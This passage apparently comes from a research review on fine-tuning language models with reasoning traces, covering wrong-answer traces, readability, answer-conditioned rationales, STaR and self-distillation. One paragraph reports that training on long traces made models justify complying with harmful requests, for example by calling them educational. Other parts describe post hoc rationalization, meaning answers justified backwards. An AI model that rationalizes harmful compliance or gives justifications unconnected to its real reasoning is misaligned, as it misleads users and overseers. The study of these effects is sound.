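Correct but brief solutions can also be poor training data. Li, Cao and colleagues trained the same model on short worked solutions from the public NuminaMath-CoT collection, and its average score fell to about 44%, roughly the same as after training with pieces from other problems. A developer who judged training data only by whether its steps were true could easily choose these solutions over QwQ's wrong answers and end up with a much weaker model.

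### Readability in DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1

Nearly all of these traces, including the bad ones, were in ordinary, readable language. Premise 1 also covers unreadable traces, and the usual evidence for that part comes from DeepSeek. It trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning on checked answers, with no example traces to imitate. The model became good at mathematics, but its traces mixed languages and were hard to follow. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the pretrained model on readable examples, then added a reward during reinforcement learning for keeping the trace in one language. Kambhampati and colleagues argue in their position paper that training for readable traces lowered accuracy.

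DeepSeek's account supports only a narrow version of this claim. The company compared training with and without the language reward and found that the reward slightly reduced performance. But the finished R1 was more accurate than R1-Zero in competition mathematics and programming, though not on every benchmark, so the more readable model was not weaker overall.

Comparing the finished models cannot show how much making the traces readable reduced performance, because R1 also went through further rounds of training on other data, which could have more than made up for a loss. The test of the language reward isolates its effect better but covers less. The reward depends on the share of words in the intended language, and a trace written entirely in English can still be confusing or false. The test therefore suggests that improving one aspect of readability slightly reduces performance, but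 it does not measure the effect of requiring correct reasoning.

R1-Zero is good evidence that a capable pretrained model does not need people or other models to supply correct traces. The content of R1-Zero's own traces may still have mattered, since long calculations probably needed correct intermediate results in the text, whatever its language.

### Transfer to new tasks

To be accurate on mathematics benchmarks, a model that learns by imitation seems to need training traces with reasonably sound and connected steps. Correct final answers in those traces seem useful but not necessary. Correct traces could matter more if a developer also wants the training to improve the model at tasks the traces do not cover.

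Yu and colleagues trained their models only on mathematics, then tested them on general knowledge, graduate-level science and programming. The table gives the average over the three.

| Student | Before training | Right-answer traces | Wrong-answer traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 17.1% | 23.5% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.4% | 37.3% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
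| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.7% | 32.2% | 31.3% |

Training on wrong answers to mathematics problems improved these scores about as much as training on right ones. This comparison has the same limits as the original, because the two sets covered different mixtures of problems and nobody checked the reasoning steps.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, where they report that training on low-quality solutions broadly harms performance on other tasks. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,000 short human-written solutions to mathematics problems, many of mixed quality with steps missing. Its score fell from 37.5% to 20.4% on a programming benchmark, from 44.1% to 38.4% on graduate-level science and from 64.2% to 52.8% on following instructions. When they instead used short solutions by Qwen3-32B to the same problems, filtered for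 right answers, all three scores rose, to 40.3%, 48.3% and 71.7%.

Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to quality. But the human solutions also differed in author and style, and Chandra and colleagues found that a paraphrase alone can change the result by several points. Ren and colleagues did not test long traces with wrong answers, so their finding does not conflict with the table above. Their finding shows that poor training data can damage abilities unrelated to its subject, which a developer who tested only mathematics would not see. Mathematics scores fell by only 3 points on one benchmark and less than 1 on another.

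Ren and colleagues also trained the same model on long traces from the Countdown game, which involve trying combinations, backing up and checking but require almost no mathematical knowledge. Its score rose from 14.7% to 41.7% on AIME 2024 and from 37.5% to 43.8% on programming. These gains support the view that models learn a procedure from traces and apply it elsewhere. InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model that was weaker at reasoning before training, gained less than one point on each mathematics benchmark, probably because it had few good ideas to try and check.

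Training length complicates all such comparisons. After one pass through long mathematics traces, Qwen3-14B-Base improved little on some other tasks and became worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it improved on nearly all of them. Researchers who stop training early could therefore blame the traces for a temporary dip. Nobody has trained models on right-answer and wrong-answer traces for that long to see whether the two groups still perform equally well.

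Training on long traces also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues searched the responses to such requests for phrases that justify helping, for example by concluding that the purpose is educational. Such phrases appeared in 6.3% of responses before training, 31.0% after training on the solutions alone and 67.3% after training on the same solutions with their long traces. The traces were about mathematics and led to correct answers, so filtering out traces with wrong answers would not have prevented this.

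### Traces that are themselves correct

A developer might also want the trained model's own traces to be correct, because users will read them or another model will learn from them. Final-answer accuracy is a poor guide to whether the traces are correct. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on DeepSeek-V3.2's solutions to questions from US medical licensing exams. On 1,273 test questions, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3% with one attempt and from 74.7% to 84.4% with a majority vote over 64 attempts.

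Another model, Kimi-K2.6, then judged the factual accuracy of each step in isolation, instructed to ignore tone and confidence. Excluding steps it marked as uncertain, it found errors in 30.6% of steps before training and 50.3% afterwards, compared with 17.3% for the teacher. On the 784 questions that the model answered correctly both before and after training, the rate still rose from 22.1% to 37.5%, so keeping only correct answers would not have removed the problem.

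These percentages depend on the judge, and Jiang and colleagues do not treat them as true error rates. The evidence for the increase is stronger than the evidence for the exact percentages. The increase appeared with every judge and set of instructions they tried, ranging from 7.7 to 19.8 percentage points, and remained when the judge could not see the right answer. A clinical expert also checked 150 steps without knowing which model had written each one, and found errors in 27.4% of the original model's steps, 40.7% of the trained model's and 2.4% of the teacher's.

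Most of the gain in accuracy came from small shifts among answers the model already gave. The majority vote became right on 159 questions, and on 123 of them the right option had been the second most common answer before training. A slight shift is enough to correct a multiple-choice answer, but the explanation also has to get symptoms, mechanisms and alternative diagnoses right. A student can imitate how a specialist discusses these without having the specialist's knowledge. Errors increased most in steps that proposed or weighed possible diagnoses, from 31.1% to 61.8%.

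Before writing any steps, the trained student gave its answer an average probability of 0.64, down from 0.75 before training, and it settled on an answer later in the trace. This suggests that it was not just justifying an answer it had already chosen, and that its answers came to depend more on the traces even though the traces contained more false statements. The traces may therefore have become more causally faithful but less correct.

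The pattern was weaker in larger students, where the error rate rose from 31.5% to 37.9% at 14 billion parameters and from 22.8% to 30.6% at 32 billion. It did not appear on a set of school science questions with short explanations. Mistral-7B, which started with much less medical knowledge, improved in accuracy from 48.6% to 67.6%, and its step error rate fell from 56.5% to 49.1%. Jiang and colleagues think the risk is greatest when the student is good enough to imitate an expert's style and the answer is little evidence of whether the explanation is right.

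The teacher's traces in this experiment were cleaner than any the student wrote, so the experiment did not test the effect of flawed traces. It does show that training a student on mostly correct traces may not be enough to make its own traces correct. It is still unknown whether correct training traces are necessary for that, because Du, Yu, Chandra and their colleagues all judged their trained models by final answers. A direct test would train one student on traces that reach right answers and another on traces that reach wrong answers to the same medical questions, then have clinicians check each student's steps. If the second student matched the first in accuracy but made more false statements, correct training traces would be unnecessary for benchmark scores but still necessary for producing traces a doctor could use.

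## Traces that train well compared with traces people can follow

A doctor who reads a model's trace needs its statements to be true and possible to follow. Bhambri and colleagues studied both properties in a simpler setting, where a model answers questions about a passage in its prompt. They trained models on correct and incorrect traces and compared these with longer traces from DeepSeek R1. They also asked people how easy the correct traces and the R1-based texts were to follow.

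### Two steps that a program can check

The earlier question about who else employed Morus Hasratyan while he worked at Haigazian University (1965–1966) comes from CoTemp QA, a dataset about facts that were true of a person at the same time. The question's prompt lists nine facts about him. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct both answered Bishop's University, where he worked from 1972 to 1975.

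The rule-built trace splits the question into two steps, classification and retrieval. Classification names the relation between the two periods: "equal" if they match, "during" if one lies inside the other, "overlap" if they partly coincide, and "mix" if the answer involves more than one relation. Retrieval copies the fact that answers the question. For Hasratyan, the relation is "during" and the fact is that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975.

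A program can check the two steps against the label and the fact recorded in the dataset. After training on correct traces, the Llama model got both steps right on this question. Qwen3-1.7B copied the right fact but labeled the relation "equal". The wrong label makes the trace incorrect, but a reader can still find the employer in the copied fact.

To make incorrect traces, Bhambri and colleagues paired each question with a wrong relation and a wrong fact but kept the right answer. After training on these traces, Qwen3-1.7B responded to the Hasratyan question by citing a job at a Lisbon university that appears nowhere in the nine facts.

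### Accuracy after training on each

The researchers repeated the experiment on two other datasets. MARCO pairs real queries from Microsoft's Bing with long web passages. Its traces name the type of question (such as "person" or "location") and copy the relevant paragraph. Facebook's bAbI tests skills such as counting and deduction, and each question requires about three facts. The table shows the share of final answers that were right.

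| Dataset and model | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.33% | 52.88% | 63.88% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.65% | 39.55% | 45.58% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.88% | 82.02% | 79.30% |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.41% | 95.21% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.41% | 86.17% |

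Incorrect traces gave Qwen3-1.7B an 11-point advantage on CoTemp QA, but the ranking of the training methods changed with the dataset and the model. Correct traces gave the best results on MARCO, and answers alone gave the best results on bAbI. On CoTemp QA, the larger Llama model did worst after training on incorrect traces. However, with 950 test questions, each CoTemp figure has a margin of error of roughly three or four points, so the differences among that model's three results could easily be due to chance. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of trace. With answers alone, the larger Llama model was 38 points more accurate than the smaller one.

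Qwen3-1.7B's score of 3.4% on MARCO is hard to interpret. The smaller Llama model reached 33.4% with the same kind of training, so something other than the lack of a trace may have caused Qwen's low score.

Bhambri and colleagues suggest that models learn the structure of a trace and ignore its meaning. The correct and incorrect traces use the same wording except for their labels and facts, so a model could learn to write the sentences and then answer from the passage. This would explain why wrong content often did little harm, but not why correct traces did worse than no traces on CoTemp QA. As may have happened with the mazes, these models may have relied on their traces and done worse when the traces were wrong, but nobody tested this by editing the traces.

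The CoTemp result is also a weaker test of wrong content than it appears, because models trained on incorrect traces still wrote many traces that contained the right fact. Qwen3-1.7B retrieved it 56.92% of the time, compared with 78.99% after training on correct traces. The smaller Llama model retrieved it 73.62% and 79.40% of the time, respectively. On MARCO, both models retrieved the right paragraph more often after training on incorrect traces than on correct ones (52.5% against 40.6% for Qwen, 43.9% against 21.4% for Llama).

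This is surprising because every incorrect training trace was supposed to contain a wrong fact. The models may have kept an earlier habit of copying relevant text, or the scoring may have been lenient. Either way, a model that writes the museum's name and dates before answering has useful information in its trace, even if it mislabels the relation.

On bAbI, by contrast, neither model ever retrieved the right facts after training on incorrect traces. Qwen3-1.7B was nevertheless as accurate as it was after training on correct traces, while the smaller Llama model was 8 points less accurate. This is the study's clearest evidence that a pretrained model can answer well after a wrong trace. But both models did even better with no trace, so they had little need for one on these questions.

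### How closely answers followed traces

Bhambri and colleagues report in their abstract that correct traces led to correct answers for only 28% of test problems. This is probably the share of all problems on which the trace and the answer were both correct, rather than the success rate of correct traces. On CoTemp QA, 42.76% of Qwen3-1.7B's correct traces came before a wrong answer, so about 57% came before a right one, compared with an overall accuracy of about 53%. For the smaller Llama model, about 48% of correct traces came before a right answer, and overall accuracy was about 40%.

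These comparisons are approximate because the overall figures seem to weight the four relations equally, although "during" accounts for 619 of the 950 questions. They suggest that answers on CoTemp QA were slightly more likely to be right when the trace was correct. On MARCO, answers seem to have been less likely to be right when the trace was correct. For both models, more than 93% of correct traces were followed by a wrong answer, a far higher failure rate than either model had overall. Bhambri and colleagues do not explain this, and it may have more to do with how they scored the answers than with the traces.

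They also ran a chi-square test, which checks whether right and wrong traces occur with right and wrong answers more or less often than they would if the two were unrelated. The result was 0.34 for one model and 2.93 for the other, both below the 3.841 needed for statistical significance. They conclude that traces and answers are independent, and Bhambri and colleagues repeat this conclusion on their project page.

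A non-significant result does not prove that traces and answers are independent. If they were, a value of 2.93 or more would still occur about 9% of the time, so the data are consistent with no link or a modest one. To support independence, the researchers would have to estimate the size of the link and show that it is too small to matter.

The test also covered only the models trained on incorrect traces. Their training data paired thousands of wrong traces with right answers, which probably taught them that the trace was a poor guide to the answer. The result may not hold for models trained on correct traces, for which the CoTemp figures above suggest a weak link between trace and answer.

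### Four texts about the same question

In the other half of the study, Bhambri and colleagues compared the rule-built correct traces with three kinds of text based on DeepSeek R1's reasoning. The first was R1's own traces for the CoTemp training questions, limited to those that reached the right answer. GPT-4o-mini wrote the other two, a summary of each trace in under 100 words and a post hoc explanation. For the explanation, GPT-4o-mini received the question, R1's trace and R1's answer, with an instruction that began by telling it that it had answered correctly.

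One question asks which position Pierre-Joseph-Olivier Chauveau held while he was a member of Canada's House of Commons, from September 1867 to January 1874. The passage lists nine other positions, including obviously false ones such as President of Singapore.

R1's trace goes through all nine positions, compares their dates and finds that Premier of Quebec and Speaker of the Senate overlap. The summary gives only these two positions and their dates. The rule-built trace labels the relation "mix" and copies the two relevant facts.

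The post hoc explanation includes the same two overlaps but rejects one on the grounds that nobody can belong to the House of Commons and the Senate at once. It concludes that Premier of Quebec is the only valid answer. The argument is plausible, but it relies on a constitutional rule that is not in the passage. It also contradicts the rule-built trace and departs from the R1 trace that GPT-4o-mini was given.

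Bhambri and colleagues recruited their 100 raters in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person saw only one kind of text, so 25 people rated each kind. Everyone saw the same five questions with the model's answers. On most items, 5 meant strong agreement with a statement. The last three rows of the table measure workload, where lower is better.

| Item | R1 traces | Summaries | Post hoc explanations | Rule-built correct traces |
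|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand why the model concluded what it did | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Consistent with the facts in the passage | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

People clearly preferred the rule-built traces, summaries and explanations to R1's traces. The rule-built traces scored highest on clarity and lowest on mental demand, but they took more effort than the summaries or explanations, perhaps because readers had to compare the dates themselves.

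The workload figures need some caution. In their companion paper on the same ratings, Bhambri and colleagues report that R1's traces were not significantly more mentally demanding than the summaries or the explanations. That is odd, because gaps of more than 1.7 points on a five-point scale, with 25 people in each group, would usually be significant. The differences in clarity between R1's traces and every other kind were significant.

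### The ranking reversed in training

The researchers also fine-tuned four models on each kind of text. R1's traces, which people found hardest to follow, gave the highest accuracy for Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. Llama-3.2-1B gained the most from them. Qwen3-8B did better with another kind of text. The rule-built correct traces, which people found clearest, gave lower accuracy than R1's traces, the summaries and the explanations.

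R1's traces are harder to read than the rule-built ones, but they also differ in style and are many times longer than the rule-built average of about 45 tokens. The experiments on mathematics showed that a change of author or style can alter accuracy even when every answer is right, so this comparison doesn't show that being hard to read makes a trace useful.

The traces also differ in which steps they include. Answering the Chauveau question requires comparing nine sets of dates with his years in the House of Commons. R1's trace includes these comparisons one at a time. The rule-built trace gives only their result, so a model that learns to write such traces has to compare the dates internally before it writes the first label. A person with the passage alongside can easily see that 1873 falls between 1867 and 1874 and would probably find nine written comparisons tedious, but a small model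 may need them.

Under this explanation, the readable trace trained poorly because it left out steps that the model needed but the reader did not. The study cannot confirm this, because it did not include a trace that made every comparison in a short, regular format. Such a trace might have been nearly as easy to follow as the rule-built one and as useful in training as R1's.

The R1 training sets may also have been smaller and contained easier questions. Bhambri and colleagues kept R1's traces only where R1 had answered correctly, whereas rules can be used to generate a correct trace for every question.

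Correctness does not explain the ranking either. The rule-built traces are correct by construction, but R1's traces are not necessarily incorrect, and in the Chauveau example R1 found both of the right facts. R1's traces were not unreadable, since they consist of ordinary English sentences and their clarity scores were above the midpoint of the scale. The experiment therefore supports only a mild form of the part of premise 1 about readable traces, which is that a model can learn more from a long-winded trace than from a concise one.

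### What the ratings leave out

The ratings measure clarity, not acceptance, because nobody asked participants whether they believed the model's answers. Bhambri and colleagues also report no ratings for the incorrect traces, so the study cannot show whether people would have noticed the errors. An incorrect trace in the rule-built format is as short and orderly as a correct one.

The highest score was for helping people understand why the model reached its conclusion, but it measures only whether they felt they understood. Such ratings can be a poor substitute for checking the explanations. One of the five explanations, on Chauveau, contradicted the rule-built trace, yet the explanations as a group scored slightly higher than the summaries for consistency with the passage. Some participants may have rated that explanation lower, but the published averages combine all five questions and so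 wouldn't show it.

With only five fixed examples, a single unusual one can strongly affect the averages. The post hoc explanations are also poor examples of the type. Several include guesses about what the user is thinking, such as that the user may be testing the model's ability to work with timelines, and so read more like a reasoning model's private notes than an explanation for a reader. A better-written rationale might score higher than 4.29, so the study is weak evidence that summaries are clearer than rationales.

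People without special knowledge could answer the questions from the passage. In their companion paper, Bhambri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that later studies recruit experts to rate traces for mathematics or programming problems. On such problems, readers might be unable to follow a two-line trace that only names the relevant theorem, and might prefer to see more of the working.

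### One text for the model and another for the reader

Bhambri and colleagues cite OpenAI's gpt-oss models as an example of the separation they recommend. These models write a trace, a summary and an answer, with the summary intended for people. Their results make a good case that this separation is possible. A developer who uses separate texts for training and for users does not have to choose between R1's traces, which led to better accuracy in three of four models, and a text that people found much easier to follow.

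Text written for readers can sometimes also be good training material. *When Internalization Fails* (2026) compares ways to shorten the text that a student model learns from in competition mathematics. Among the shortened texts, what the teacher model writes after it finishes reasoning gave the best balance of accuracy and length, and it did better than generic summaries of the same length. Text written after the reasoning is often meant for a reader.

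Bhambri and colleagues did not test the full setup, in which a model trained on R1's traces answers new questions and readers see only a separate rationale for each answer. They based their GPT-4o-mini texts only on traces that reached correct answers, but a model in use also makes mistakes.

Developers who separate the texts also have to decide how closely the reader's version should follow the trace. The summary of the Chauveau trace kept both of R1's conclusions, so it showed readers what R1 had written, including any mistakes. The post hoc explanation added a new argument and dropped one of the conclusions. A summary can be only as faithful as the trace it shortens. A rationale written afterward can also give reasons that aren't in the trace, and someone then has to check them.

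## Rationales written from a known answer as training data

A rationale that passes every check a reader could make may still be poor training material. The reader already has the answer and needs reasons to accept it, so a good rationale can state the answer first and then support it. But a student model has to solve problems whose answers it has not seen, and a rationale that starts from the answer does not show the model how to find one.

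Developers train models on rationales written from a known answer because they often have many problems with answers but few worked solutions. The model then learns to write similar rationales without being given the answer.

### STaR and the missing hint

The best-known method of this kind is the Self-Taught Reasoner, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues described in *STaR* in 2022. They started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and a few example reasoning traces. Each round had five steps.

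1. The model writes a trace and an answer for each question in a training set.
2. If the answer is right, the trace joins the training data.
3. If the answer is wrong, the model tries again with the right answer added to the question as a hint.
4. If the new trace ends in the right answer, it joins the training data without the hint, as though the model had solved the question unaided.
5. The developers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on these data, and the new model begins the next round.

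Without the hints, the model learns only from questions it can already answer, and progress stops once it solves no new ones.

On CommonsenseQA, a five-option multiple-choice test, GPT-J reached 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone, 68.8% with STaR but no hints, and 72.5% with STaR and hints. Hints also sped up early learning on addition problems, where accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, hints made little difference. Accuracy was 10.7% with them and 10.1% without, and the version with hints ran for 12 more rounds.

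Zelikman and colleagues left open when and why hints help.

### The traces a hint should produce

Ideally, a hint would lead the model to traces that it could have written unaided and that reach the right answer. Let q be the question, a the right answer and r a trace. *RAVR* (2025) uses Bayes' rule to derive the probability that each trace should have:

p(r | q, a) = p(r | q) × p(a | q, r) / p(a | q)

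Here p(r | q) is the probability that the model writes the trace when it sees only the question, p(a | q, r) is the probability that it then gives the right answer, and p(a | q) is its overall probability of answering correctly. A trace gets little weight if it is an ingenious argument that the model would never have found or a common line of thought that seldom leads to the right answer.

Suppose a model has two ways of solving a certain kind of problem. With probability 0.2 it writes a derivation, which reaches the right answer 90% of the time. With probability 0.8 it guesses an answer early and argues for it, a shortcut that reaches the right answer 10% of the time. The model is right with probability 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26, so the ideal share of derivations among rationales that reach the right answer is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%.

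A developer can get this mixture without showing the model any answers, by keeping only the traces that end in the right answer. This is usually called *rejection sampling*, and *CoTranslator* (Tang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for it. The remaining traces follow the ideal distribution. If a student learned to copy them, and its derivations and shortcuts worked as often as before, it would be right about 65% of the time. After a second round, derivations would make up 95% of the training data. STaR can improve a model this way even without hints.

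Now suppose the developer shows the model the answer. The model no longer has to guess, so every shortcut ends in the right answer and the filter rejects nothing. If nine in ten of these traces are shortcuts, the student learns to write derivations only 10% of the time. Its accuracy on new problems is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, which is worse than the original 26%, even though the training data contained no wrong answers.

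The formula penalises shortcuts because they would rarely have led to the answer, but putting the answer in the prompt removes that penalty. Some papers write p(r | q, a) for whatever a model produces when given the answer, which can be confusing because that distribution can be very different from the ideal one.

*Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness* (2026) proves that traces from the ideal distribution are at least as good on average as the model's unaided ones, provided that better traces are no less likely to reach the right answer. This condition can fail on yes/no questions. If shortcuts are right half the time and a weak model's derivations only 40% of the time, keeping only traces with right answers reduces the share of derivations from 20% to about 17%. Rejection sampling is also slow on hard problems, since a model that succeeds once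 in 1,000 attempts needs about 1,000 attempts for each trace the developer keeps. Developers are most tempted to show the model the answer on these problems.

### A test that changed only the prompt

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much training on rationales written from a known answer harms a model. Qwen3-8B wrote traces for 935 mathematics problems under two prompts. One gave only the problem, and the other added the right answer and asked for reasoning that leads to it. The researchers kept only traces that ended in the right answer, then fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-8B on each set.

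| Training data | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 95.2% |
| Answer-blind traces | 95.1% |
| Answer-blind traces, cut to the length of the answer-conditioned ones | 95.0% |
| Answer shown, with a request for reasoning that reaches it | 78.9% |
| Answer shown, with an instruction to derive it first | 90.7% |
| Gold data from the full corpus | 90.8% |

Training on reasoning traces written with the answer known lowered scores by 16.2 points compared with training on traces written without it. The gap grew with difficulty, from nothing on the easiest level of MATH-500 to 27 points on AIME competition problems. In a similar experiment with short Python programs, the gap was about 9 points, even though every program in the training data passed its tests.

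The answer-blind traces did not improve Qwen3-8B either, which is unsurprising because the model had written them itself and had little room to improve. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a weaker model, rose from 79.6% to 89.7% after training on its own answer-blind traces and to 82.4% after training on answer-conditioned ones. Answer-conditioned traces can therefore help a model but provide less than a third of the gain from answer-blind ones.

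Lee and colleagues also conclude that answer-blind traces work better than gold data, but they trained the gold-data model on the full corpus, which covers several subjects, rather than on the same 935 problems. The gap of about 4 points therefore does not show that a model's own traces are better than gold solutions to the same problems.

Unlike the answer-blind prompt, the harmful prompt showed the answer and asked for reasoning towards it. To separate these two effects, the researchers kept the answer visible and changed the request. An instruction to derive the answer from scratch and state it only at the end recovered 11.8 of the 16.2 points lost, or about 73%, though they report two-thirds. Two more neutral instructions brought accuracy to 93.7% and 94.3%. Most of the harm came from asking the model to justify the answer, while seeing the answer lowered accuracy by about one point.

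### The line that states the answer

Lee and colleagues attribute much of the harm to answers that appear too early. For each trace, they divided the position of the first mention of the right answer by the trace's length. For example, a trace of 20,000 characters that first mentions the answer at character 3,000 has a ratio of 0.15. They call a trace "answer-first" if this ratio is below 0.2.

By this measure, 47.4% of the answer-conditioned traces and 26.6% of the answer-blind ones were answer-first. The measure is rough, as the rate for answer-blind traces suggests. An answer such as 2 can appear early by coincidence, and a model may solve an easy problem quickly and spend the rest of the trace checking its answer.

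The researchers then trained separate models on the answer-first traces and on the other answer-conditioned traces. In one run, the model trained on answer-first traces scored 64.2% and the other scored 86.2%. Models trained on answer-blind traces for the same two groups of problems scored 94.0% and 94.8%, so a difference between the problems does not explain the gap. Over three runs, answer-first traces lowered scores by an average of 16.9 points more than the other answer-conditioned traces did.

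They also deleted one line from each answer-first trace, the line that first stated the answer, which was typically about 1.4% of the text. Accuracy rose from 64.2% to 88.8%. This suggests that most of the text was usable training material, even though Lee and colleagues describe these traces as justifications written backwards from the answer. Nobody checked the individual steps, so worse reasoning may explain some of the remaining gap.

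One line could be so harmful because it trains the student model to state an answer before working one out. On a new problem, that answer is a guess, and the rest of the trace may serve to justify it, as the shortcuts do in the invented example.

The trained model picked up some of this habit. Among problems that it, the original model and the answer-blind model all solved, 45.2% of its traces were answer-first, compared with 35.8% for the answer-blind model. Part of the gap arises because its traces were longer, so the same number of characters made up a smaller fraction of the whole. When the researchers counted characters instead, the gap was 2 to 4 points. The model also failed to give a usable answer within the token limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind model.

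Nobody has edited these students' traces to test whether the answers still depend on them, so it is unknown whether the training also made the traces less faithful.

Across eight models, the loss ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points and closely followed how much more often a model wrote answer-first traces when it could see the answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which did not write them more often, lost the least. Eight models are too few to establish the exact relationship, but a developer can measure this tendency with little effort on a sample of traces before training.

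### Asking the writer to hide the answer

*Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that telling the writer to withhold the answer until the end does not solve the problem. A developer might try this if early answers cause most of the harm. Reverse chain-of-thought generation means writing a trace from a question and a known answer. The paper's questions came from users of a chatbot website, and each "answer" was a full response by Qwen3-Max.

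They measured in three ways how strongly the answer had shaped a trace, which they call anchoring.

- *Lexical anchoring* is the share of the answer's words that also appear in the trace. It excludes words already in the question and gives rare words more weight.
- *Trajectory anchoring* is the amount by which seeing the answer reduces a model's uncertainty about the next token of the trace, averaged over all tokens. If the uncertainty is 1.5 bits without the answer and 1.1 bits with it, the score is 0.4 bits.
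- *Probabilistic anchoring* is the share of a model's uncertainty about the answer that the trace removes. If the answer carries 2 bits of surprise per token given only the question, and 0.5 bits given the trace as well, the score is 75%.

In the notation used earlier, with H for the uncertainty (entropy) of the next token, trajectory anchoring is the average over positions t of

H(next token | q, r up to t) − H(next token | q, a, r up to t).

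A high score for probabilistic anchoring is not always a bad sign, because a sound mathematical derivation should make its answer almost certain, just as a trace that copies the answer would. The measure is more informative for open-ended requests, where good reasoning leaves many responses possible.

The table gives the scores under each instruction, which Peng and colleagues rescaled against reference texts. Lower scores mean less anchoring.

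| Instruction to the writer | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how to get from the question to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with a threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model that writes the rationale to hide the answer slightly reduced the number of words it borrowed from the answer but made each token depend more on it. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid stating it, much as people who try not to think of a white bear keep thinking of one. The scores measure this dependence but not its cause, so the psychological explanation is only an analogy. Whatever the cause, a trace can lead directly to the answer without naming it, and a student model trained on such traces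 gets few examples of the false starts and checks it will need.

To fix this, they have the writer first plan the trace as a list of steps. Each step has one of eight labels, such as planning, inference or backtracking, and a short description that leaves out specific results ("calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5"). The writer then follows this plan to write the full trace. It has the answer throughout, but the plan gives it something else to follow.

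The skeletons reduced all three kinds of anchoring and made better training data for chatbot tasks. Qwen3-8B scored 50.8 on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, after training on ordinary answer-conditioned traces. It scored 51.5 when the writer had to hide the answer and 56.3 with skeletons. Fine-tuning the writer to reliably produce skeletons raised the score to 59.5.

Mathematics scores were much less encouraging. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B fell from 70.0% before training to 33.3% after training on ordinary answer-conditioned traces, and the best version with skeletons reached only 44.2%. The training requests contained little mathematics of this kind, which probably explains some of the drop. Peng and colleagues did not report an AIME score for a model trained on answer-blind traces for the same requests, so it is unknown how much of the drop came from conditioning the traces on answers.

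Skeletons did even worse with mathematical training problems. Tang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on several kinds of trace written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy was 27.2% with rejection sampling, 21.7% when the model writing the traces was told to hide the answer, and 7.7% with skeletons. The ranking was the same for the five other student models they tested. A plan without results may be enough for a chatbot response, but a mathematical step often depends on the exact result of the previous step.

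Tang and colleagues propose translation instead. They collected an answer-conditioned trace and a rejection-sampled trace for each problem, and trained a small model to turn the first into the second. The translator takes only the answer-conditioned trace as input, so it can convert traces for many other problems, including hard ones for which rejection sampling would take many attempts. Two student models with 4 billion parameters kept 95% of the accuracy that rejection sampling gave, with about 36% of the computation. The four larger student models kept only 80–86%.

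The translator helped most when the writer was Kimi K3, which tended to state answers early even when told to hide them. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 7.4% when trained on Kimi K3's untranslated traces and 26.2% when trained on the translated ones. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that much of the harm comes from where the answer appears.

### Teachers that see the solution

Some developers use the known answer without asking a model to write a trace from it. In *on-policy self-distillation*, a student model writes its own attempt at a problem. A copy of the same model acts as the teacher and predicts each next token of that attempt, using a worked solution that the student doesn't see. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's.

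In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), showing the teacher the solution raised the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts from 76.4% to 95.9%. But some of the words the teacher favoured referred to private notes, so they don't help a student without those notes.

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) compares teachers that see only the question with teachers that also see the solution. The teacher and student are copies of the same model. When the teacher reasoned at length and the student answered with its thinking mode off, teachers that saw only the question improved students with 4 and 8 billion parameters by 16 to 23 points on new problems. Teachers that also saw the solution improved them by 6 to 11 points. The solution was useful when both copies had thinking on, because without the solution they made identical predictions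 and the student had nothing to learn.

*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) describes a simple test of whether a teacher derives its answers. The researchers replaced the right answer in the teacher's prompt with a random wrong one. Teachers that relied on a supplied answer ended at the wrong answer about four to five times as often as teachers guided by a trained prompt. A developer could run the same test on any model that writes traces from a known answer.

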